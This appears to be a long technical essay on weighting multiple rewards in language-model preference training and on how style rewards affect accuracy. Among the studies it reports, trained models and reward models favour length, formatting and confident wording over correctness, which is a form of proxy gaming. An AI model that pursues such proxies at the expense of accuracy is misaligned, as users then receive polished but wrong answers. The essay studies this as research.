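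In the researchers' tool-calling runs, the effective weights were 9.6, 16.0 and 20.7 degrees away from the nominal weights with two, three and four rewards respectively. The 9.6-degree difference turned a nominal ratio of 2 to 1 into about 1.4 to 1. These angles are for rewards normalised across the whole batch, and the researchers didn't record them for GDPO, which normalises within each prompt. Much of the correlation between rewards came from their design, which set the other rewards to zero whenever the accuracy reward was zero. Separate scores for honesty and style could be much less correlated, or move in opposite directions.

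Their method, WAS-PO, multiplies the normalised rewards by C^(−1/2) before adding them, so that the nominal weights apply to the uncorrelated components. This can give one of the original rewards a negative weight. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, the lighter reward goes into reverse when

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

If two rewards have weights of 1.0 and 0.3, WAS-PO makes the smaller weight negative once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights would become 2.94 and −2.01, which would train the model to avoid whatever the second reward measures.

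Researchers trained a small model on school mathematics, with a weight of 1.0 on correct answers and 0.3 on using a set phrase or a box for the final answer. The format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. The checker accepted the last number in an answer if it found no phrase or box, so the model could drop the format without losing accuracy. Under GDPO, the format reward and accuracy both rose to 0.86.

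With three tool-calling rewards, WAS-PO achieved a higher average training reward than GDPO in all seven runs, by 3.8% overall. With four rewards, it was 3.9% ahead over three runs. But it wasn't more accurate on held-out prompts. With three rewards, WAS-PO scored 0.438 and GDPO 0.446, a difference that could be chance. With four rewards, WAS-PO scored about 0.03 lower in the two runs with available results. With two rewards, it was behind even in training. WAS-PO also normalises across the batch instead of within each prompt, so the experiments with three and four rewards don't show which change produced the training gains.

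Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend WAS-PO for improving held-out accuracy, and they advise developers to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing. When two rewards have a correlation of 0.94, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2, WAS-PO would reverse the lighter one whenever its weight was less than about 70% of the heavier one's.

### What should a weight apply to?

The methods differ because the weights mean different things in each. A developer may want the weights to apply to the raw rewards, so that a point of one reward always counts for 0.7 and a point of the other for 0.3. In that case, a reward that varies more should have more influence, and correlation between the rewards needs no correction. GRPO keeps this ratio within each prompt, but it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which changes how much each prompt counts.

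Hu and colleagues also keep the weights on the raw rewards. They object only to how GRPO scales the total, since one reward with a large spread can determine almost all of the scaling. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total's variance. CorrGRPO therefore divides by a quantity based on the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. On the four coding models, it beat GRPO's average score by 0.8 to 4.2 points. But for any one prompt, this changes only the size of the reward's contribution to the update, not its direction, so it wouldn't restore honesty's lead in the worked example.

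GDPO suits developers who want the weights to divide influence among rewards that have first been given the same spread, while WAS-PO suits those who want each weight to apply to the part of its reward that the others don't share. Olaleye and colleagues mention another option, in which each weight sets the covariance between the total and the corresponding normalised reward, but they don't test it.

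The right interpretation depends on what the scores mean. A reward model's scores usually have arbitrary units, so there is little reason to preserve them. But if the developer has deliberately set a larger penalty for a wrong dose than for a wrong date, normalising within each prompt can erase the difference. Ichihara and colleagues warn that giving normalised rewards equal weights can be a problem when one objective matters more than another, and give safety and style as an example.

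The MO-GRPO paper also tests a version that measures each reward's average and standard deviation once, on a separate dataset, and uses those figures throughout training. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO led the model to exploit the readability reward, though MO-GRPO did slightly better. The figures differ between datasets, which can make training unstable. But this approach would put the honesty and style rewards on comparable scales while still penalizing a wrong dose more than a wrong date on every prompt.

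## When more style must mean less accuracy, and when it need not

Putting style and honesty on comparable scales is not enough to determine how a given set of weights will affect the finished model. With a KL penalty, we can calculate the effect exactly in an idealised case, where the policy can represent any distribution over answers and training continues until no further improvement is possible.

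### The best policy for a set of weights

Write R(y) for the weighted sum of rewards, Σ_i w_i · r_i(y). The exact solution given earlier, applied to one prompt, is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for R(y) and substitute it into the objective, which is the average of R(y) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The result is

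β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the unique best policy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls π* an exponential tilting of the reference model, and lists style among the criteria that developers combine into one reward. π* depends on the weights and β only through the ratios w_i / β, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β.

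Now suppose the developer raises the style weight by a small amount δ and changes nothing else. This multiplies the probability of each answer by about 1 + δ · (s(y) − E[s]) / β, where s(y) is the answer's style score and E[s] is the policy's average. Answers with above-average style become more likely and the others less likely. If a(y) is the accuracy of an answer, average accuracy changes at the rate

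dE[a] / dw_style = Cov(a, s) / β

Cov(a, s) is the covariance, which is positive when more stylish answers also tend to be more accurate. Accuracy doesn't have to be one of the rewards for this to hold, because a can be any measurable property of an answer, including errors the honesty reward misses.

The covariance between style and accuracy has to be measured across different answers to the same prompt. A model might answer easy questions correctly and fluently, and hard ones wrongly and clumsily. Style and accuracy would then be correlated across the whole dataset, but training can't turn a hard question into an easy one. A developer can estimate the covariance before training by sampling about a dozen answers to each prompt, scoring each answer for both qualities, and averaging the per-prompt covariances. This estimate predicts only the effect of a small change in the loss weight, because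 the covariance changes as the policy changes.

### Four answers and two reference models

Suppose each answer scores 0 or 1 for accuracy and for polish. The accuracy weight and β are both 1, and the developer raises the style weight from 0 to 2. The table shows the rounded probability of each kind of answer for two reference models. Both models are accurate half the time and polished half the time, but accurate answers are rarely polished in model A and usually polished in model B.

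| Answer | A, reference | A, style weight 0 | A, style weight 2 | B, reference | B, style weight 0 | B, style weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and polished | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Accurate only | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Polished only | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| All accurate answers | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

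The same change in the style weight lowers accuracy from 0.73 to 0.50 in model A and raises it to 0.88 in model B. The covariance at a style weight of 0 is −0.12 for A and +0.12 for B, so the rule correctly predicts the direction of each change and roughly predicts its size.

The developer can recover Model A's lost accuracy by also raising the accuracy weight to 2. Accuracy then returns to 0.73, and polish reaches 0.73, up from 0.36 when the style weight was 0. But the model drifts further from the reference model, with the KL divergence rising from 0.11 to 0.49. In practice, this drift could make the reward scores less reliable.

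If the reference model never gives an answer that is both accurate and polished, no choice of loss weights can produce one. The share of answers that are accurate and the share that are polished then can't add up to more than 1, and once they reach 1, more style must mean less accuracy. A question might come close to this case if its correct answer needs four caveats and the raters dislike caveats. In practice, an answer that the model almost never samples has the same effect as one it never samples.

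### The Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results from achievable models that no other achievable model dominates, so it depends on which models count as achievable. If drift is not penalized, the front in the four-answer example is a single point, a model that is always accurate and always polished. If the developer limits drift, the front is a curve, and moving along it towards polish always lowers accuracy.

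This is true even for model B. At a style weight of 2, its KL divergence is 0.49 and its accuracy is 0.88. An accuracy weight of about 2.9 with no style weight would give an accuracy of 0.95 at the same KL divergence. Training for style therefore raised accuracy by 15 percentage points from its level before the change, but left it 7 points below the highest accuracy possible at that KL divergence. Both figures are correct, and a paper could report either as the effect of style on accuracy.

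With drift held fixed, the ratio of the weights determines how much accuracy is lost per point of style gained, for small changes along the front. With a weight of 1 on accuracy and 2 on style, raising style by one point would lower accuracy by about two points.

### Does a weighted sum miss part of the front?

A common objection to fixed weights is that they can't reach every point on the front. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, make this case for language models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

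1. With fixed weights, training looks for the highest weighted total. On a graph of accuracy against polish, results with equal totals lie on a straight line, and training pushes the line outwards until it only just touches the achievable results.
2. Where the front bends inwards, the line always touches something on either side of the dent before it reaches the results inside.
3. Fronts for language models do bend inwards, because scores depend on the parameters in a highly non-linear way.
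4. Fixed weights therefore miss some good compromises.

Maximising a weighted sum of accuracy and polish can miss a balanced model even when no other model beats it on both. Suppose only three models exist, with accuracy and polish of (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50. Shifting weight towards either measure raises the total of one extreme model and leaves the balanced model at 0.50, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model.

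The argument is weakest in its claim about language models. A developer with the two extreme models could choose between them at random for each prompt, and the average scores would be 0.55 for both qualities, which is better than the balanced model. A single policy can do the same by giving each answer the average of the two models' probabilities. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* that expected reward is linear in those probabilities, even though it is highly non-convex in the model's parameters. The non-convexity can make the best policy hard to find, but the set of results that policies can achieve is still convex.

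Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for problems in which a policy takes a sequence of actions. They also found that, without a further term in the objective, nearly every set of weights leads to an extreme policy. In the three-model example, any accuracy weight above one half selects the first model, any weight below it selects the second, and at exactly one half all mixtures of the two tie. Adding a strongly concave term, which favours spread-out probabilities, prevents this problem. The KL penalty has the same effect in preference training, because the probabilities in π* shift smoothly as the weights change.

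A model can score well on average and still give bad answers. If half its answers are correct but curt and the rest are charming but wrong, it doesn't help someone asking about paracetamol. Takakura and colleagues give an example in which maximising the weighted sum of rewards does produce a compromise. Answers lie on a scale from 0 to 1, one reward is 1 − y² and the other is 1 − (1 − y)². Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy for equal weights always answers 0.5 and scores 0.75 on both rewards, while alternating between the extremes would average 0.5. But if users can draw two answers and keep the one they prefer, a model that spreads its answers evenly over the scale averages 0.83 on whichever reward the user cares about. The model that always answers 0.5 still scores 0.75, because both answers are the same.

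The reply about mixtures also holds only if the network can represent any mixture, which a finite network may not be able to do. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied small linear networks that predict several quantities through a shared hidden layer. When the layer had at least as many units as there were tasks, every task could reach its best loss at once, so the front was a single point and any weights reached it. With fewer units, a weighted sum generally missed parts of the front, especially balanced results. In their illustration, three tasks share one hidden unit, and the balanced result lies in a valley where separate surfaces meet. As a remedy, they propose randomising between models, which again produces a mixture.

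A large language model has far more capacity than three objectives would seem to need, but that doesn't guarantee that it falls under the first case. Hu and colleagues' networks give a separate output for each task, whereas style and honesty labels often apply to the same answer. The proofs also don't show that gradient steps will find the best policy. Whether fixed weights miss useful compromises in a real language model is therefore an open empirical question, and the geometry alone isn't enough reason for a developer to reject a weighted sum.

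### Even weights give uneven results

Even when a weighted sum can reach the whole front, evenly spaced weights can cover it badly. The next table uses reference model A again, with the two weights adding up to 1 and β lowered to 0.1.

| Weight on style | Accurate answers | Polished answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

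Raising the style weight from 0.75 to 1 improves polish by less than 0.2 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 55 points. A developer who tried only weights of 0 and 1 would miss the model that scores 0.97 on both and might conclude that polish and accuracy are incompatible.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, a paper from May 2026, worked out how fast the result moves as the weight changes. For one prompt, with weights of w and 1 − w on two rewards, and with the KL penalty counted in both objectives, the speed is

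v(w) = (1/β) · √( w² + (1 − w)² ) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

This is the covariance rule applied to the difference between the two rewards. The variance is large when the policy still gives many answers on which the rewards differ, and small when nearly every answer scores well on both, as happens near equal weights in the table.

For language models, the speed isn't known in advance, so SURF starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a model at each for a while, and measures the distance between neighbouring models' scores. It then moves the weights closer together where the distances are large and further apart where they are small, and continues training. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training the small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the facts.

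With SURF, the largest gap between neighbouring models was 2.9 times the smallest, compared with 5.9 times for even weights. Hypervolume, the area of results that a set of models dominates, rose from 3.76 to 4.03. Averaging the parameters of the two extreme models gave a hypervolume of only 0.75, whereas in Rame and colleagues' summary experiments parameter averaging nearly matched summed rewards. These figures are noisy, as they come from ten batches of 64 prompts and the standard deviation of SURF's gap ratio (5.35) was larger than the ratio itself. The researchers also report no repeated training runs for this test. The improvement in spacing is plausible given the theory, but the evidence for a better front is weak.

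### Changing the weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity

Lu and colleagues' study of dynamic weighting is closer to the question of style. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematical problems, using simple rules to give each solution a reward of 0 or 1 for correctness, for conciseness and for clarity. They trained the comparison models with fixed reward weights that favoured accuracy, favoured conciseness and clarity, or were equal.

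One of their two methods keeps the user's weights on the objectives and scales the whole reward. It multiplies the reward by up to 2 when the latest model extends the front on validation problems, and by 0.5 when it doesn't. Under GRPO this scaling may have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor shared by all the answers in a group. So the gain they report for GRPO with accuracy-focused weights, from 83.2% to 85.0% correct, could be chance.

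The other method does change the ratio. At each step it computes a gradient for every objective and takes its dot product with the sum of all the gradients:

I_i = g_i · Σ_k g_k

It then multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with I_i, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the other objectives' gradients. During training, the weight on conciseness fell quickly to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept rising, which fits the researchers' view that conciseness is easier to learn.

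To keep the gradients additive, they dropped the KL penalty and effectively switched off the usual limits on each update. They also let the learning rate decay, whereas the earlier experiment had kept it constant. The table compares this method with fixed weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for conciseness and clarity, as reported in each experiment. REINFORCE and RLOO are other reinforcement-learning methods. Each cell gives accuracy, average length in tokens and the clarity score.

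| Training method | Fixed weights, first experiment | Fixed weights, second experiment | Changing weights, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.7%, 650, 0.970 | 83.5%, 842, 0.950 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 77.8%, 676, 0.985 | 75.5%, 1,361, 0.825 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 83.0%, 565, 0.967 | 83.0%, 824, 0.940 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

In the second experiment, changing the weights generally helped. But the fixed weights from the first experiment did about as well under GRPO and gave much shorter answers under the other two methods. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from settings that suited the fixed weights badly. However, Lu and colleagues report better trade-offs for both of their methods in further tests on another dataset and another model, all with the same constant learning rate.

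The fixed-weight runs also give some direct evidence about style. In the first GRPO experiment, halving the accuracy weight from 0.5 to 0.25 left accuracy at about 83%, while answers became shorter and slightly clearer. With fewer than 500 test problems, a difference of a point or two means little, but a large drop in accuracy would have been visible. But rule-based clarity in mathematics is very different from charm in medical advice, and results based on these rewards can't show whether a pleasant explanation makes a false claim more likely.

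### Three meanings of "cost"

Strictly, a fall in accuracy after training for style is a trade-off only if the model is on the front, meaning that no achievable model has the same polish, no more drift and higher accuracy, though people tend to use the term more loosely. Better training can't remove a trade-off in this strict sense, and one model can't suit everybody. Gans proves that if two sets of weights favour different answers, a model trained hard enough on one set falls short of the best available answer under the other. If the same answer is best under both, as the accurate and polished one is in the four-answer example, this loss disappears as β shrinks.

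Accuracy can also fall because the developer combined the objectives badly. The model is then behind the Pareto front, and another run could have kept the style gains and lost less accuracy. The cause could be gradient conflict that the weights handle poorly, a reward with more influence than its weight suggests, or an unlucky learning rate. The two fixed-weight RLOO runs in the table above used the same weights and reached the same accuracy, but one gave slightly clearer answers that were 259 tokens shorter, so the other run's extra length did not improve accuracy or clarity.

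The remaining possibility is that accuracy falls as a side effect of training on style with no content objective. The loss then includes no penalty for inaccuracy, so the covariance alone determines how accuracy changes. For reference model A, a style weight of 2 and an accuracy weight of 0 give polish of 0.88 and accuracy of 0.27, down from 0.50 before training. Raising the accuracy weight to 1 brings accuracy back to 0.50 and lowers polish only to 0.81, with slightly less drift. A study that trains only for warmth or polish and then finds more errors has measured this side effect, but that result doesn't show how much of the damage a modest accuracy weight would have prevented.

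A hidden style reward can have the same effect when the developer believes the objective is about quality. Gans writes such a reward as α · q + (1 − α) · s, where q is true quality and s is a feature that raters reward although it isn't part of quality. By the covariance rule, optimising slightly harder lowers true quality when

Cov(q, s) < −( α / (1 − α) ) · Var(q)

If α is 0.4 and the two parts vary equally, this happens when their correlation is below about −0.67. With a weaker negative correlation, true quality still rises at first, but more slowly than the reward does.

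### An experiment to tell them apart

One experiment could separate the three. Researchers would train copies of the same model on the same prompts, some for style alone, some for accuracy alone, and some for both across a wide range of weights. They would train another group on something irrelevant, such as a preference for certain harmless words, to measure how much drift alone reduces accuracy. Each group would need several values of β, its own search over learning rates and repeated runs. Judges not used in training would score accuracy and polish, and the researchers would compare models with the same KL divergence from the starting model.

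If a small accuracy weight restores most of the lost accuracy with little loss of polish, the drop in accuracy was mainly an avoidable side effect. If a different learning rate, normalisation or way of combining gradients gives more accuracy at the same polish and drift, the original setup was at fault. If accuracy still falls as polish rises after all these changes, the trade-off is probably real, though someone could still find a better method.

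Even then, the trade-off might come from the starting model. The researchers could check by fine-tuning that model on answers whose style has been polished but whose claims are unchanged, then repeating the sweep. In the four-answer example, this would move the reference model from A towards B, and the same style weight that had lowered accuracy could then raise it.

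## How style is already hidden inside helpfulness ratings

An experiment like that needs style and accuracy rewards that measure different things. A helpfulness reward usually measures some of both, because raters and judge models tend to favour answers that are longer, more heavily formatted or more confident, even when they are no more useful. A developer who then adds a separate style reward counts style twice.

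Suppose a reward model's helpfulness score is

r_help = usefulness + 0.5 · polish

and the developer adds a reward for the same polish, with weights of 1 on helpfulness and 0.3 on style. The total is usefulness + 0.8 · polish, so most of the weight on polish comes from a term the developer regards as content. If the polished paracetamol answer is two points ahead on polish and one point behind on usefulness, the helpfulness score rates the two answers equally, and the style reward then puts the dangerous one ahead. Setting the style weight to zero would still leave 0.5 on polish. Removing it entirely would take a style weight of −0.5, but in practice nobody knows the hidden share in advance.

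### Style in the labels and in the reward model

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested how strongly different kinds of label depend on style. For pairs of answers, they predicted which one the rater had preferred with

P(first answer preferred) = σ( a · D + b · Z )

where D is the difference between the answers' scores from a reward model, and Z stands for differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They then compared the predictions with and without the style term. Including it made a substantial difference for votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare chatbots, and for labels from GPT-4. It made little difference for HelpSteer2, whose raters followed detailed guidelines. That fits the near-zero correlation between helpfulness and verbosity in those ratings, and it suggests that careful rating can keep much of the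 length bias out. But Z only counts words and markup, so it would miss a preference for confident wording.

Reward models can exaggerate biases in their labels. WorldPM, the reward model in that study, was trained on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. Its predictions correlated with length more strongly than the users' votes did, though the correlation tended to weaken with more data and larger models. Early in training, its predictions matched users' preferences 82% of the time when users had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly level while the second slowly rose. Most preference datasets are far smaller than 15 million pairs, so a reward model trained on one may still rely heavily on length when training ends.

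A small share of misleading labels can strongly bias a reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment in which 0.7% of the training pairs favoured bold text over the same text without bold, and another 1.4% did the same for lists. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Filtering the data reduced the bias, but the reward model then did substantially worse on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

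RM-Bench tests whether a reward model weights correctness above style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each correct and each incorrect answer comes in three versions (plain, longer, and longer with Markdown formatting), which gives nine pairings. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy pairings, the incorrect answer has it in the three hard ones, and the styles match in the other three. A reward model that does well on the easy pairings and badly on the hard ones is using length or formatting as a substitute for correctness.

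Newer tests cover more than length and markup. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses seven parts of JudgeBiasBench, including assertiveness, sentiment and sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematical questions. The incorrect answers average 184 words, the correct answers 171, and lengthened versions of the correct answers 477. Such a set can also reveal the opposite fault, where a reward model rejects a correct answer because it is long.

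### What preference training changes inside a model

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what a model learns from UltraFeedback's preferences. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as em dashes or flattery. The researchers left two Gemma-2 models unchanged and trained only a small network that turns features up or down. They trained it with SimPO, a loss similar to DPO but without a reference model or KL penalty.

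A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features covered Markdown, lists and punctuation, while "alignment" features covered honesty, ethics and safety. To see which groups mattered, the researchers switched off the trained network's adjustments to each group and measured the preference loss again. They also trained new versions that couldn't adjust style features.

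| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of active features that were style | +155% | +256% |
| Change in the share that were alignment | −44% | −54% |
| Preference loss after training | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with style adjustments switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss with alignment adjustments switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| TruthfulQA score after training | 56.1 | 62.1 |
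| TruthfulQA score when trained without style features | 60.1 | 62.8 |

Switching off the style features increased the preference loss far more than switching off the alignment features. Per feature, the effect was about 37 times as large in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as large in the bigger one. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the models learned to treat presentation as a proxy for quality.

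The result is less clear for ordinary preference training. The small network made the models' writing much worse. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero. Ordinary training of all the parameters with the same loss raised the smaller model's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 61.4 and lowered the larger model's from 61.0 to 59.4, so learning from these preferences doesn't always make a model less truthful. When the larger model could not adjust style features, its loss still fell to 2.62, close to the 2.46 it reached with them. It could apparently fit most of the preferences without them, unless some of the remaining features also carried style under different labels. The sorting of features was only moderately reliable, and its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.45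 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The bias can also build up when a model generates its own training pairs. Kim and colleagues found that the features favoured in training drifted further from the original human preferences over successive rounds. Their method counters this drift by assigning features to new prompts in the original proportions and requesting those features in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model.

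### Length corrections and their side effects

The 2024 paper FLAME found that rewards favouring longer, more detailed answers could encourage false claims. If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. FLAME's training method, an early response to this problem, added preference pairs chosen for factuality.

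Other methods correct for length itself. In DPO, a developer can add a length margin. Suppose the aim is to maximise the reward minus a charge of α for each token. Solving for the reward as before gives

L = −log σ( m + α · ( |y⁺| − |y⁻| ) )

where m is the usual quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, and |y⁺| and |y⁻| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer is longer by an amount worth one point, the pair's multiplier on the first training step is 0.27 instead of 0.5, because length already explains part of the preference. If it is shorter by the same amount, the multiplier is 0.73. SamPO, another correction, calculates the DPO loss from equal numbers of tokens. It uses every token of the shorter answer and a random selection from the longer one.

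In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this with GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs for each. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right.

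Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers suggest this happens because hedges take up space and reward models tend to score unhedged text as confident. When the model can no longer gain reward from length, it gains more from sounding certain. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra confidence caused the errors or whether the shorter answers left out helpful reasoning. A length penalty might also favour flattery. In a separate test, when people described conflicts in which they were at fault, answers that took their side were about 125 characters shorter on average.

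Correcting reward scores for length can create a bias towards shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction method. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. This matters because training compares answers to the same prompt, and a developer who looked only at the overall figure would have missed the new bias.

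### Random labels on pairs that differ only in style

Length is only one aspect of style, and a developer may not be able to list the others. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse two ways DPO learns to rely on features that don't affect quality. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with something that does affect quality, so that DPO attributes part of the preference to it. Adding more preference pairs of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

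Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in style, and labels the winner at random. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on such a pair is

L_tie = −½ · log σ(m) − ½ · log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest at m = 0, as it was for the paracetamol pair with opposite labels and equal weights. Here, though, the developer wants that result, because the policy should treat the two styles equally. The strength of the push towards m = 0 depends on tanh(m/2), so it is zero when the policy is indifferent and grows as the policy favours either style more strongly.

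The extra pairs add training time, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, keep only those that should help most. Their simplest rule needs no gradients and picks the pairs with the largest margin in either direction. They report that their selection rules reduced reliance on style about as much as random selection did, but with fewer pairs.

Tie training depends on the judgement that two answers are equally good. In the discussion of *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the method, a reply accepts that ties can't improve a model beyond what the labeller's best available check can detect. If one answer contains a wrong dose that nobody noticed, randomly labelling one of the two as preferred trains the model to be indifferent to the error.

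### Style-debiased DPO

Random labels weaken the style bias that comes from the other pairs, but don't remove it. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, try to cancel it exactly. They wanted to help a model recall facts from documents it had recently trained on. An obvious way is to use DPO with a reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. But many of the model's own answers are correct and differ from the reference only in length and wording, so ordinary DPO also trains the model away from correct answers. Their method changes this in three steps:

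1. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, gives each of the model's answers a score from 0 to 1 for factual agreement with the reference answer or, when the correct answer depends on details in a long document, for accuracy against the document. Let p be the share of pairs that score below 0.5, which count as factually wrong.
2. Training uses the factually wrong pairs in the normal direction. It reverses the others, so that the model's own correct answer becomes the preferred one.
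3. The reversed pairs get a weight of p/(1 − p), and the others a weight of 1.

The loss is

L = −log σ(m) for a factual difference, and −( p / (1 − p) ) · log σ(−m) for a difference in style only

The calculation assumes that the margin m is the sum of a part due to facts and a part due to style, and that the style part is the same for every pair. At the start of training m is zero everywhere, so all pairs push equally hard apart from their weights. Suppose two of five pairs contain a factual error and the other three differ only in style. Then p is 0.4 and the weight is 2/3. If each pair contributes one unit of style, the total is

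2(+1) + 3(−2/3) = 0

The two factual pairs still contribute two units of factual correction, because the reversed pairs have no factual difference. Ordinary DPO would give the same correction along with five units of style. Dropping the three style-only pairs would still leave two units of style.

Yamamoto and Kawahara tested the method on QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long texts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on synthetic documents about the texts, then had to answer from memory. About two thirds of its own answers in the preference data were factually correct. The second test, AToKE, covers facts that change over time. For example, a model should be able to name the footballer Brian Kidd's club both before 1974, when he played for Manchester United, and afterwards, when he played for Arsenal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All the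 QuALITY preference runs used the same learning rate.

| Training | QuALITY, best checkpoint | QuALITY, end of training | AToKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2 | – | 88.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.0 | 54.6 | 73.8 |
| Ordinary DPO without style-only pairs | 56.1 | 55.6 | – |
| SamPO | 57.3 | 57.3 | – |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2 | 58.0 | 98.2 |

The QuALITY gain is modest. Three runs of style-debiased DPO scored 59.2%, 59.9% and 56.6%, and the lowest was below SamPO's only run. Style-debiased DPO beat dropping the style-only pairs by three points at this learning rate, but by only 1.3 points at twice the rate.

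The AToKE results are stronger evidence, though they come from one run per model. Ordinary DPO did the most harm where most of the model's own answers were already correct. Qwen3-8B, whose own answers were 87% correct, lost 36 percentage points, while Gemma4-E2B, whose answers were 27% correct, lost about one. Style-debiased DPO improved Qwen3-8B by 5 points and Gemma4-E2B by 23. However, the judge model that sorted the pairs also marked the AToKE answers, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

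### Do style and fact really add up separately?

The cancellation fails if the style gap differs between the two groups. Suppose the two factually wrong answers differ from their references in style by 1.5 units instead of 1. The total is then 2(1.5) + 3(−2/3) = 1, so a third of the style signal from the factual pairs remains.

Yamamoto and Kawahara's length data give a rough idea of the size of this effect. In the multiple-choice pairs, the reference answers averaged 61 words, the model's wrong answers 146 and its correct ones 134. If length stands in for style and the reference answers were equally long in both groups, about 14% of the style signal would remain. The same calculation gives 9% for free-text questions. The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation for this data. But the researchers note that individual answers vary widely in length, and that cancelling the average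 difference doesn't remove the effect of a correlation between style and fact.

The guarantee also applies only to the first training step, and the finished models did change in style. The average answer to a QuALITY question grew from 28 words to 200 at the best checkpoint, partly because the model recalled details of the story before choosing an option. On questions that only the model trained with style-debiased DPO got right, those details usually included the answer. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from the longer style of answer, in which case style and fact didn't contribute separately. By the end of training, 14% of the answers ran to the length limit, mostly because the model kept repeating a sentence.

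Better recall didn't make the models more truthful in general. Style-debiased training lowered TruthfulQA scores by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all four experiments, while ordinary DPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.3 points. QuALITY and AToKE have short, checkable answers. For open-ended advice, a judge would find it harder to decide which pairs differ only in style. If the judge missed an error in a pair, reversing that pair would train the model to repeat the error.

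### How a style-biased judge hides lost accuracy

The same preferences affect evaluation. Suppose a judge's score is accuracy plus half of polish, both measured out of 100. A training run that raises polish by 30 points and lowers accuracy by 10 then raises the score by 5. If the reward model has a similar bias, training and evaluation will both favour the less accurate model. In tests with SOS-Bench, from 2024, judge models' preferences did not correlate with direct measures of knowledge, safety and instruction-following.

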